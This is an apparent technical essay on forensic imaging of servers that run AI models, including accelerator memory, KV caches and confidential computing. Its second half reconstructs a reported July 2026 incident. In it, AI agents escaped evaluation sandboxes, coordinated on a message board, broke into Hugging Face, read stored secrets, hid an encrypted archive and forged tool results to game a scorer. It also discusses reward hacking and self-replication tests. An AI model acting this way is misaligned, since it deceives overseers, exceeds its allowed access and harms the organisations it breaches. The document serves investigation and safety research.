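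The examiner can also compare the connections in the memory image with those recorded at the switch, after correcting for differences between the clocks. If a connection is missing from the image, something on the host may be hiding it, or it may have closed during a nine-minute copy before the tool reached the relevant memory page.

The switch will miss traffic that used another route, such as a mobile connection, and malicious software that sent nothing during the recording. If the traffic was encrypted, the record may show which computers communicated and when, but not what they sent.

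### Reading firmware chips separately

After copying memory and turning the machine off, the examiner can connect a separate reader to the motherboard's firmware chip and compare its contents with the manufacturer's file for the same version. Reading the chip through the host's software is much less reliable, because hostile firmware could return a clean copy.

Even on sound machines, the chip's contents won't match the manufacturer's file exactly, because the chip also stores settings and serial numbers. The examiner has to separate this data from the code before comparing the code with the file. If the manufacturer doesn't publish the file, a chip from an identical, trusted machine can serve as the reference.

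A match applies only to the chip the examiner read. Drives, network adapters and management controllers have their own firmware, which is often harder to reach. The reading also shows only what was on the chip when it was read. An intruder may already have restored the original firmware, or changed only the copy running in memory.

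## Reading a server that runs an AI model

An AI server has drives, main memory and firmware like any other server, so the same acquisition procedures apply to them. It also has accelerators, which are processors such as GPUs that run the model and usually have their own memory. That memory contains most of the running model, but an ordinary memory image does not include it.

### Where the model's state is

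A language model consists mainly of weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers produced by training. They are stored in files on a drive or on network storage. The program that runs the model and answers requests, called the serving software, copies the weights into accelerator memory when it starts. The weights stay the same while the model answers requests, unless the owner continues to train it.

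The model handles text as tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or parts of words. For each token in a conversation, the accelerator calculates sets of numbers called keys and values, which the model uses again for every later token. The serving software stores them in the key-value (KV) cache.

*KV-Rescue* (2026) gives the size of this cache per token as:

2 × L × h × d × b

L is the number of layers in the model, h the number of key-value heads in each layer, d the length of each key or value, and b the number of bytes per number. With 80 layers, eight heads, a length of 128 and two bytes, the result is 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB, per token. *KV-Rescue* gives the same figure for a model with 72 billion parameters. A conversation of 100,000 tokens then takes up about 33 GB.

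At four bytes each, 100,000 tokens take up only 400 KB, and serving software normally handles them in main memory. An examiner who wants to know what a user and the model wrote should therefore search main memory first.

Many AI systems also include an agent program, which passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a command line. It runs on the main processor, so examiners can look for its code, logs, passwords and access keys as they would for any other program.

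| State | Usual location | After a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Files on a drive or network storage | Remain |
| Working copy of the weights | Accelerator memory | Lost |
| KV cache | Accelerator memory, sometimes main memory or remote storage | Lost, except for parts on storage |
| Current prompts and replies | Main memory | Lost unless the software logged them |
| Agent program | Main memory and drives | Files and saved logs remain |
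| Credentials | Main memory, sometimes configuration files | Stored copies remain |

A serving system can move the KV cache out of the accelerator's memory. According to *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026), the serving program vLLM moves older blocks out only when space there runs out. According to *PatchKV* (2026), a serving system can also keep an agent's cache in main memory or on remote storage while the agent waits seconds or minutes for a tool to respond. A main memory image may therefore include the cache of an idle conversation but not of an active one.

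### Why a memory image leaves out the accelerator

Some physical addresses lead to devices rather than main memory. When a server starts, its firmware assigns ranges of addresses to each PCIe device and records the start of each range in the device's base address registers (BARs). If the processor reads an address in one of these ranges, the request travels over PCIe to the device, which returns the data. An accelerator can expose its own memory through such a range.

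Suppose a server has 2 TiB of main memory, and one GPU's window starts far above it, at physical address 0x400000000000. A memory acquisition tool copies the ranges that the firmware lists as main memory and skips the window because reading device addresses can freeze the computer.

The window may also be smaller than the accelerator's memory. If it covers 256 MiB, software has to move it about 300 times to read 80 GB.

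A DMA reader could in principle request data from the window too. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* explains that a PCIe device reads another device's BAR addresses the same way it reads main memory. Servers already use this method, and NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client* describes a driver module that lets certain network adapters read and write GPU memory directly.

But this route normally depends on the host's software. NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* says that NVIDIA's kernel driver must pin the GPU memory, or hold it in place, for the transfer. A forensic reader that bypasses the driver can probably reach only what the driver has already exposed. The IOMMU may block the request, and AMD's *Troubleshoot BAR access limitation* (2026) warns that transfers between devices can also fail because of limits on the physical addresses the devices can use.

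*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA GPUs, reports that a host's administrator can freely read GPU memory and control registers through the BARs when confidential computing is off. An examiner with administrator rights might therefore be able to copy the memory without NVIDIA's driver. They would still need the host's kernel and would have to work out how to control the GPU, because NVIDIA doesn't publish full register specifications.

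If a DMA reader did work at 190 MB per second, it would take about seven minutes to copy the 80 GB of memory on one accelerator and 56 minutes to copy eight in turn. The delay would matter little for the weights, which don't change while the model answers requests. But the KV cache changes with every token, so a copy of an active conversation would mix data from different moments.

### Memory inside the accelerator's package

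Most data centre accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips. The manufacturer bonds these stacks into the same package as the processor and connects each one with more than a thousand data wires. Because HBM has no slot or removable module, an examiner can't move it to another computer or insert an interposer.

Cui's machine for reading frozen memory chips can't read the HBM stacks, because they have no contacts an examiner can reach. Cutting open the package would probably damage the memory, and would take far longer than DRAM normally keeps its data without power.

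Moving the whole accelerator card to another server doesn't help either, because its memory loses power during the move. Restarting the original server might preserve some data if the accelerators stay powered, but their firmware or driver may clear the memory before the examiner can read it. If the memory uses error correction (ECC), the accelerator may have to overwrite all of it at startup, as servers do with ECC main memory.

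### What researchers have recovered

*SoK* (2026), a review of research on anti-forensics, says GPUs have received little attention. The more recent studies of AI models mostly examine main memory or storage.

*Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) presents Zen, a tool that recovers a model's program code along with its weights. An examiner may need both, because a customised model won't run without the code for its unusual layers. Zen correctly identified the base model behind each of 21 models, including Llama 3. In an example involving a drone, it found 59,054 functions in the memory image, picked out the 342 that belonged to the model, and identified the model as a modified version of YOLOv5, a program that recognises objects in pictures.

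For these tests, the researchers copied only main memory, with LiME, which runs in the host's kernel. They assumed that nobody had tampered with the image and that hardware memory encryption didn't interfere. The results are therefore good evidence of what an accurate image can contain, but they don't show that an examiner can get such an image from a hostile host.

In *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues recovered conversations from ten Android apps that run language models on the phone. Across 60 test configurations, their tool recovered all the tokens and KV cache data for the text that the model could still use. It also recovered, on average, about a third of the tokens from older text that the model could no longer use. In one app, the KV cache stayed intact in memory after the user deleted the chat.

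The tool can interpret the cache only with the exact model that produced it, so Xu and colleagues took the model file from the phone's storage. They could then load the recovered cache and question the model about the earlier conversation. The model's answers are weaker evidence than the recovered tokens because they may be false. Deleted conversations may also disappear sooner on a busy server, where new requests need the same space.

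Storage can preserve conversations too. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, found prompt histories, configuration files and stored models left by Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three programs for running models locally. Jeong, Lee and Park (2025) also found chat records, along with files that users had uploaded or models had generated. A company's own serving software may keep different records, so the examiner should check its logging settings.

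### An image of GPU memory

The clearest demonstration with GPU memory is an older paper, *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024). Its tool, AiP, recovered 30 models by combining an image of main memory with an image of GPU memory. LiME captured the main memory, and a feature of CUDA-GDB captured the GPU memory. CUDA-GDB is a debugger for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs. When a process starts using the GPU, CUDA creates a pipe, a channel through which programs exchange data. Writing to the pipe stops the process and saves its GPU memory.

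AiP needs both images because the GPU holds the weights as long runs of numbers, with nothing to mark where one tensor ends and the next begins. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as the weights of one layer. The records that describe the tensors are in main memory. AiP uses them in this order:

1. It finds the Python process in the main memory image and searches the objects that Python is tracking for the model.
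2. It collects the name and shape of each layer's tensors.
3. It searches for lower-level records that match those names and shapes, and reads the memory address in each one.
4. It checks whether the address belongs to a valid region of the GPU image, and discards records of tensors that the program has already released.
5. It copies the numbers at the remaining addresses and loads them into a new model with the same structure.

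For example, the first layer of one image recognition model had a 3 × 3 × 3 × 32 tensor of 864 weights. AiP found three possible records for the tensor and eliminated two. The third gave the location of the weights in the GPU image.

The largest model had about 95 million weights, and its recovery took almost six hours. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters is about 11,000 times larger. Recovery time would not necessarily grow in proportion to size, since one model with 16 million weights took nearly three times as long as another with six million weights but many more layers. But the study does not show that AiP would work on a model spread across several accelerators or servers.

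These studies all relied on software running on the machine under examination:

| Study | What it recovered | How it obtained the data |
|---|---|---|
| Zen | Model code and weights | LiME in the host's kernel |
| Xu and colleagues | Tokens and KV cache | The app's memory and storage on a phone |
| AiP | Weights from main and GPU memory | LiME and NVIDIA's debugging software |

In *A step in a new direction*, Bowen, Case and colleagues (2024) located the NVIDIA driver's records in main memory. These records can help show which processes used the GPU, but the study didn't recover the contents of GPU memory. An earlier study, *Data remanence and digital forensic investigation for CUDA Graphics Processing Units*, investigated whether an examiner could extract leftover data from several types of GPU memory.

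No one appears to have published a demonstration of physical acquisition from a complete AI server, including its main memory, all its accelerators and its storage. Examiners can combine methods that researchers have tested separately, but the combination may not work.

### Moving accelerator memory into main memory

If an administrator cooperates, checkpointing, which saves a running program so that it can resume later, may offer another way to copy an accelerator's memory. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) describes how CUDA checkpointing freezes work on the GPU and moves the GPU's data into main memory. An ordinary acquisition tool could then copy the data from there.

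The transfer time is roughly the amount of data divided by the transfer speed, so moving 80 GB at 20 GB per second takes about four seconds. The server needs enough free main memory to hold the data, and writing it there may overwrite other evidence. The examiner should therefore copy main memory both before and after creating the checkpoint.

A checkpoint designed for fast restarts may leave out the data the examiner wants. The system in *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* discards the KV cache's contents and keeps the weights out of the checkpoint, because saving them would slow the restart. An examiner would have to change these settings, preferably after testing the changes on another server.

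### GPU confidential computing

GPU confidential computing extends the protection of a confidential virtual machine to the GPU. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) lists three modes for NVIDIA's H100: CC-Off, CC-On and CC-DevTools. Confidential computing on the H100 requires protection on the main processor, such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP.

Turning it on closes several paths to an examiner:

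- **The BAR window.** A firewall in the GPU stops the host from reading the protected region of GPU memory and most control registers. The researchers behind *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* tested the registers on an H100 by trying to read the whole 16 MB range, in about 4.2 million separate reads. Some registers remained readable.
- **The PCIe connection.** The H100 encrypts the commands, programs and data that cross it, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). A probe on the connection would therefore record ciphertext.
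- **Links between GPUs.** The H100 doesn't protect NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, so confidential traffic between them has to go through the host. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains.

The GPU also does not release its session keys until attestation succeeds. Chuang and colleagues reused a GPU attestation from a different computer, but reusing an attestation doesn't decrypt data that a protected GPU already holds.

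Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* says that the B100, a Blackwell accelerator, introduced HBM encryption, but its researchers couldn't test one. *CloakLM* (2026) says weights remain in HBM as plaintext on both Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell, and that the hardware only controls who may read them. The disagreement hardly matters to an examiner, because even if the HBM holds plaintext, the firewall blocks the host from reading it and the package prevents direct access to the memory chips.

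The remaining option is to ask the tenant, who may be able to save the GPU's contents or copy the weight files from inside the virtual machine. The tenant may also have encrypted the stored weights and arranged to release the key only after successful attestation. If so, the weight files on the server's drives are unreadable without the tenant's help.

### Reassembling a model of 1.05 trillion parameters

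Suppose a model has 1.05 trillion parameters and stores each in one byte, so its weights occupy about 1.05 TB. A server with eight 80 GB accelerators has 640 GB of accelerator memory, enough for at most 61 per cent of the weights. The owner therefore runs the model on two such servers. If the software divides the weights evenly, each of the 16 accelerators holds about 65.6 GB of them, which leaves about 14.4 GB for the KV cache and other working data.

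When a model is split evenly across two servers, an examiner who copies only one gets half of it. A single server with eight 192 GB accelerators could hold the whole model, so the examiner needs to find out which hardware the owner used before deciding what to seize.

Serving software can put the first half of a model's layers on one server and the rest on the other. It can also split the matrices within each layer. For example, a matrix with 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns takes about 268 MB at one byte per weight, and the software might give each of eight accelerators 2,048 columns, or about 34 MB. If the examiner joins these pieces in the wrong order, the matrix will be wrong even if every byte in the images is correct.

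To reassemble the model, the examiner needs to know:

- which servers and accelerators were running it, and the number that the serving software gave each accelerator
- where each tensor begins and ends in each accelerator's memory
- the full shape of each tensor, and which part each accelerator held
- how the software stored the numbers
- the order of the layers and the code that connects them

An examiner can easily overlook the number format of the weights. The byte 0x3C represents 60 as an ordinary integer, but 1.5 in a common 8-bit floating-point format. In many models, the software also multiplies groups of weights by stored scale factors. Without the right format and scale factors, an examiner who has copied the bytes accurately will still get the wrong weights.

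Much of this information is in the main memory of the two servers or in the serving software's configuration files. The examiner should therefore copy both servers' main memory even if the aim is only to recover the weights.

### Why the stored files are usually easier

The weight files survive a power cut and contain the whole model in a documented arrangement. A GGUF file, for example, records the model's architecture, its number of layers and how it stores the weights. The examiner therefore doesn't have to follow memory addresses or join pieces from 16 accelerators.

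The model's files may be unavailable because the owner has encrypted them or loads the model over a network from another country, as Oygenblik and colleagues point out in their work on AiP. The accelerators may then hold the only readable copy within the examiner's reach.

A stored file may also differ from the running model. The owner may have kept training the model after loading it, or replaced the file while the old version was still running. In a simulated case, Oygenblik and colleagues gradually added a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular pattern, by training models on altered traffic signs. Examining the original file would have missed it. A test limited to querying the running models also found nothing, but a test on the weights AiP recovered detected it every time.

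If the examiner has both the file and an accelerator image, they can compare a few tensors from different layers. The serving software may have rearranged the weights or converted them to another format, so the examiner should first apply the same changes to the file. Otherwise, the tensors may differ even if nobody tampered with the model. If they match, the file is probably the right one, though the comparison could miss small changes elsewhere. A complete set of weights lets the examiner run and test the model, but it doesn't directly show its goals.

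### Before cutting the power

The examiner first needs to know whether readable weight files exist and where they are. If they are on a local drive and the examiner has any necessary keys, cutting the power doesn't put the stored model at risk. If they are on network storage, the examiner should try to get a copy from the storage system itself before disconnecting the server.

If conversations matter, a cooperating administrator can stop new requests from reaching the servers and overwriting the KV cache. The administrator should leave the serving software running, because closing it normally releases its accelerator memory. The examiner copies each server's main memory first, then uses a debugger or checkpoint to copy the accelerators' memory.

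On a locked server, the examiner cannot log in to run these tools, so the drives are usually the best source for the weights. A DMA reader may still recover prompts, credentials and disk keys from main memory if the IOMMU allows it. On a hostile server, the kernel could falsify an accelerator image, like any other copy made by software, so the stored files are again the better source if the examiner can decrypt them.

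## Limits when an AI system controls the host

An examiner has to treat a server as a hostile host if an AI system has administrator rights on it, whether the owner granted those rights or the system gained them without permission. The same three conditions apply: the examiner needs a path that the host's code does not control, the examiner must be able to decrypt the content, and the data must still exist.

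Some claims about hosts controlled by an AI system have been demonstrated in published accounts of real events. Others are inferred from how the hardware works or from related cases, and some are conjecture, with no published example.

### What administrator rights do not control

A kernel grants rights to accounts and does not check whether a person or a model chose the command. This implies that an AI system with root access has the same powers over a machine as a human intruder with root access. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reached a similar view of a real intrusion in July 2026, which used known techniques with new speed and autonomy.

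Once an examiner removes a drive, no program on the host can change its contents or intercept reads from it. Routine forensic practice demonstrates this, although altered drive firmware can still return false sectors. A reader with its own processor and power supply runs the examiner's program and keeps running when the host's software is turned off, but the host may limit what a DMA reader receives. A person at the rack can also pull the power cords, regardless of what the software does.

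An agent often runs its commands on one machine while the model that chooses them runs on another. Root access to the first does not automatically give control of the second. The examiner should therefore find out which machine they have before cutting power. The machine that runs the commands probably holds the agent's tools and files, and the one that runs the model holds the loaded weights and KV cache.

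### How investigators reconstructed the July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. They worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet, but on 8 July they reached it through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. They also used Artifactory as a message board. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and gained administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of machines managed together.

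Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside storage account the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, conducted a third investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

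| Investigator | Main records | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | More than 17,000 logged actions | The log covers what the agents did, apparently without the model's reasoning |
| OpenAI | Security alerts, preserved files, and transcripts from training and evaluation | Wijk and colleagues did not check the company's report |
| Wijk and colleagues | A copy of the message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts with written reasoning | Parts are missing, single actions have no exact times, and some entries are false |

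None of these accounts mentions a forensic image of a drive, main memory or an accelerator. OpenAI did "reimage" compromised machines, which here means rebuilding their software. It also preserved Artifactory's storage on 5 July, after an earlier compromise, but doesn't explain how. Outside specialists may have made images that the reports leave out. OpenAI (2026) says the security company CrowdStrike helped from the early days of the response, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions forensic specialists without naming them. The case shows how much investigators can learn from logs, but it doesn't test physical acquisition.

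The logs were open to tampering, like any record that passes through a hostile host. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of their transcripts contained false tool results, which agents had produced while testing ways to mislead the automated scorer. All the examples they found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. A memory image of the machine running the tools might have provided a separate check if someone had made it in time.

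Wijk and colleagues compared 100 messages from the board with the transcripts, looking for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90 per cent of the board activity. This check is limited because agents had gained administrator access to the board's host by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. Wijk and colleagues saw no successful deletion or editing of messages, but they had no transcripts from that later period.

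The volume of data was another problem. The message board's storage held about 20 million entries, and most transcripts were very long. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the reading. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out deliberate deception. Hugging Face also used a model to read its logs. Commercial services rejected the attack commands Hugging Face submitted, so it switched to GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, and ran it on its own computers.

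### Settings made before the examiner arrives

The examiner has to work with the settings already in force, whether the manufacturer, the owner, a human intruder or an AI system chose them. For example, the IOMMU may block a DMA reader, or the processor may encrypt memory. Most such protections are ordinary defaults, so a blocked reader isn't evidence that anybody intended to obstruct the examination.

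In the July case, agents obtained rights broad enough to change many software settings. On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including some credentials for security software, and gained root access to the machine running one Artifactory container. The published reports do not describe agents changing an IOMMU, memory encryption or firmware setting, so the idea that a system would change such settings to hinder an examiner is conjecture.

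A skilled human intruder could make the same changes, but would probably take longer. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in one worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. An examiner who has to travel to a data centre and get permission to open a server may arrive after the settings have changed several times.

Segal and colleagues conclude that fully reliable evidence requires early capture and hardware the examiner can trust, which favours installing equipment before an incident. A failed reading during an incident may therefore be due more to earlier decisions than to the system under investigation.

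### Data already deleted or encrypted

Physical access doesn't recover data that has been overwritten in memory or erased from flash cells. This limit has been demonstrated, and it applies whether a person, an AI system or a routine maintenance program deleted the data.

In July, investigators lost some records through ordinary operations. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI switched to a new Artifactory instance on 6 July, which erased the messages on the earlier board. OpenAI says it had preserved the old instance's storage the day before, and its timeline dates individual messages from May and June, so some record of them must have survived. However, Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the switch. Resetting the agents' containers also removed small parts of many later transcripts.

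Hugging Face said the attacker used a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. When a sandbox closes, the server can reassign its memory to another program. This suggests that an examiner who images the server a week later will find little of what the sandbox held, even if nobody tried to hide it.

An AI agent can also encrypt data. One agent downloaded a private 16 MB archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public Hugging Face dataset. An image of the drive holding those parts would be accurate, but the parts would be unreadable without the key. The key might be in the agent's transcript, which records the commands the agent ran.

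An AI system may leave more evidence than a human intruder, who can plan an attack without writing anything down. Agents like those in July write out much of their reasoning, so the text is at some point in a computer's memory and perhaps in a log. Wijk and colleagues could read it because OpenAI had saved it. If the operator doesn't save it, the examiner has to reach the right machine while the text is still in memory.

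### Keys held on another machine

An examiner who removes an encrypted drive may copy every sector and still lack the key because it is on a different machine. For example, a model server might request its drive's key from a key management service at startup.

OpenAI's response is an example of weights under separate protection. It moved the affected research model's checkpoints (saved versions of its weights) into restricted storage and began "rekeying" them, which normally means replacing their encryption keys. Anyone who removed a drive from that storage would probably need OpenAI's help to read it, though OpenAI doesn't say where it keeps the keys.

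The limit is much the same with a human suspect who keeps a key on a server abroad. But a person can also memorise a password, and an investigator can ask for it. An AI system has no memory apart from its hardware, so any key it has is in its weights, its current text or its stored files. That hardware may be out of reach, and a key stored in the weights would be very hard to find by searching for a run of bytes.

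The key service may be more useful than another attempt to read the drive. Its operator may be able to release the key under a legal order. If the service logs requests, the log can also show which machines requested the key and when, without relying on records from the suspect server.

### Copies on other machines

A forensic image captures only one machine. It may contain traces of the AI system being copied elsewhere, but it cannot show that no other copy exists. Investigators already face this problem with human intruders, who can send stolen files to many places.

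It helps to distinguish an AI agent's working material, such as tools, credentials and messages, from the model itself. Agents can leave this material on other machines. In the July case, they stored payloads and credentials in the outside storage account, exchanged commands through a Hugging Face dataset, and ran programs in a container that someone else had rented.

On 19 July, agents running one OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents, running a different OpenAI model, had left in Artifactory's cache, and used it to regain administrator access. The earlier agents did not need to be running for this to work. An examiner who seizes a model's server but overlooks files the model left elsewhere may miss what another system needs to continue the same activity.

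Copying the model itself is a larger task. OpenAI's report describes no theft or copying of weights by the agents. For the 1.05 TB of weights in the earlier two-server example, a connection carrying 125 MB per second would need:

1,050,000 ÷ 125 = 8,400 seconds, or 2 hours 20 minutes

A transfer of that size should be visible in a switch's traffic records, even if encryption hides its contents. The files could sit on an ordinary drive afterwards, but running the model at a useful speed would require suitable accelerators. Smaller models need much less storage space and accelerator hardware.

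The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured some of the abilities involved. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested models on 86 tasks in 20 groups, including obtaining computing power and copying weights out of a simple test system. The best model had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. AISI cautioned that an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and said it had seen no model try to self-replicate spontaneously.

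These results demonstrate many of the separate steps under test conditions. It is still an inference that a current model could complete all of them against real defences, but the inference is stronger than it was in 2025 because the July agents defeated real security controls, which AISI's simplified tests did not fully represent. Neither AISI's tests nor the July reports show an AI system keeping a large model running elsewhere without the owner noticing, which is a different task from breaking into a company.

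An investigator can reasonably search for copies of the AI system without assuming that they exist. Network records, cloud bills and access logs for the stored model weights are better places to start than the memory image of one server.

### Rented hardware that the investigator cannot reach

The July agents used machines and accounts belonging to several organisations. They gained root access in a container that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing provider, and sent requests to Hugging Face from it. Modal said that the agents had not breached its platform or the isolation between customers. Some of the OpenAI and Hugging Face systems that the agents entered also ran in public clouds.

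When an AI system controls a rented server, the company under attack may be unable to remove a drive or attach a reader, because it doesn't own the server and may not know which building it is in. The provider has physical access and may also be able to pause a virtual machine or copy its virtual drive from outside, although confidential computing can still keep the memory unreadable.

Cooperation can replace some physical access, as it did in this investigation. OpenAI arranged to preserve the files in the outside storage account before removing them, and those files linked the two companies' inquiries. But an account holds much less than a full server image. Deleted files, other customers' data and the provider's own logs stay with the provider unless it agrees to search them or a court orders it to.

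This limit comes from who owns the machines and where they are, and it applies equally to human suspects. Van Leenen's work on hosting companies that refuse to help investigators dealt with the same difficulty. An AI system might use more rented machines at once than a person could manage, so an investigator would need more requests and legal orders. This is a reasonable inference because the July agents used several outside services within a few days, but nobody has published a case in which the number of machines defeated an investigation.

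### What a complete copy of the weights shows

Even if an examiner could run a complete, accurate copy of the model, they could not look up the system's goals, because the file has no entry that lists them. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token given some text, and what it does depends partly on the text and tools it receives.

After the intrusion, OpenAI created a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. An examiner who has only the weights may therefore see quite different behaviour from that of the system that was running. The results are OpenAI's own, and it describes related experiments as preliminary.

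To reproduce the agents' behaviour in July, an examiner would need the task, the tools, the time limit and perhaps the other agents' messages, as well as the weights, because the circumstances were unusual. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's tests, and some of these were probably impossible. The 198 made up 22 per cent of all tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had longer to work.

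Rare behaviour is easy to miss. If a model does something once in 1,000 runs on average, the chance that 100 independent test runs will show no example is:

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90 per cent

If an AI system shows a behaviour in one run out of 1,000, an examiner would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. This assumes the examiner has recreated the conditions that produce it.

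Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. Researchers can identify patterns of activity linked to particular ideas and trace some of the steps that lead to an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that its tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only question the model failed. This shows that weights can help an investigator find a planted objective, particularly alongside training data. No published method appears able to read a complete list of aims from a large model's weights,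 and the claim that one will exist is conjecture.

Being able to run the AI model also helps investigators. Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and restricted it. They could read what it had written, but could not test whether a different task or instruction would have changed its behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

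### What logs and agent files add

Unlike a copy of the final weights, training records can show how a habit developed. OpenAI used its models to review millions of past transcripts and found that cheating had increased during training runs that contributed to the research model. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden software library from the library's outputs. Instead, it found a way to reach the library, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI's account demonstrates that training rewarded such behaviour, but the conclusion that this caused the July intrusion is a well-supported inference.

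An agent's files can show plans that passed from one run to another. The agent that started the main message board later met a second agent with the same task and more time remaining. It sent the second agent a file of notes and findings, and the second agent later assigned work to hundreds of others. An examiner with only the weights would not learn of this exchange, and one with the board but no transcripts would see the assignments without most of the reasoning behind them.

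These records are most clearly valuable where the investigators disagreed about what the agents were trying to do. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline of about 17,600 actions, reconstructed from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test solutions. An employee who worked on the analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent wasn't trying to break things and had been somewhat cautious. OpenAI also said that the agents were looking for solutions online.

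Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and reached a different conclusion, that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents had already worked out the answers that the scorer required, but believed that it would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not included that check.

The action logs could hardly have revealed this mistake, because searching for solutions and searching for details of the scorer may involve the same commands and files. The reasoning is therefore better evidence of purpose, and Wijk and colleagues' conclusion is probably closer to the truth for most of the agents. Their conclusion is still an inference, because a model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its actions, and another model had selected and summarised many of the passages that the investigators read.
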